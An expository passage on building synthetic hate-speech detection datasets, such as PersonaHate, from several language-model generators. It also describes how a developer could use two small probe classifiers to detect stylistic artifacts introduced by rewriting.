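Using several generators makes a classifier less likely to learn any one model's quirks. *PersonaHate* warns that classifiers trained on an earlier set of generated hate speech may still learn the quirks of its six generators, because GPT-4's texts were formulaic while an older model produced forum-style fragments. The texts in *PersonaHate* come from eight models, and several judges label each text. In controlled comparisons, using more than one generator improved the classifier more than the extra data alone explained. Mixing generators works only if each contributes to both labels in similar proportions, which won't happen automatically when models refuse at different rates.

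A developer could check for many new artifacts by training two small classifiers. One would learn to tell the rewrites from the originals, and the other would learn to predict the harmful label from style alone, using features such as length, punctuation and spelling. If the second does much better than chance on the augmented data and no better than before on the originals, the rewriting has added an artifact.
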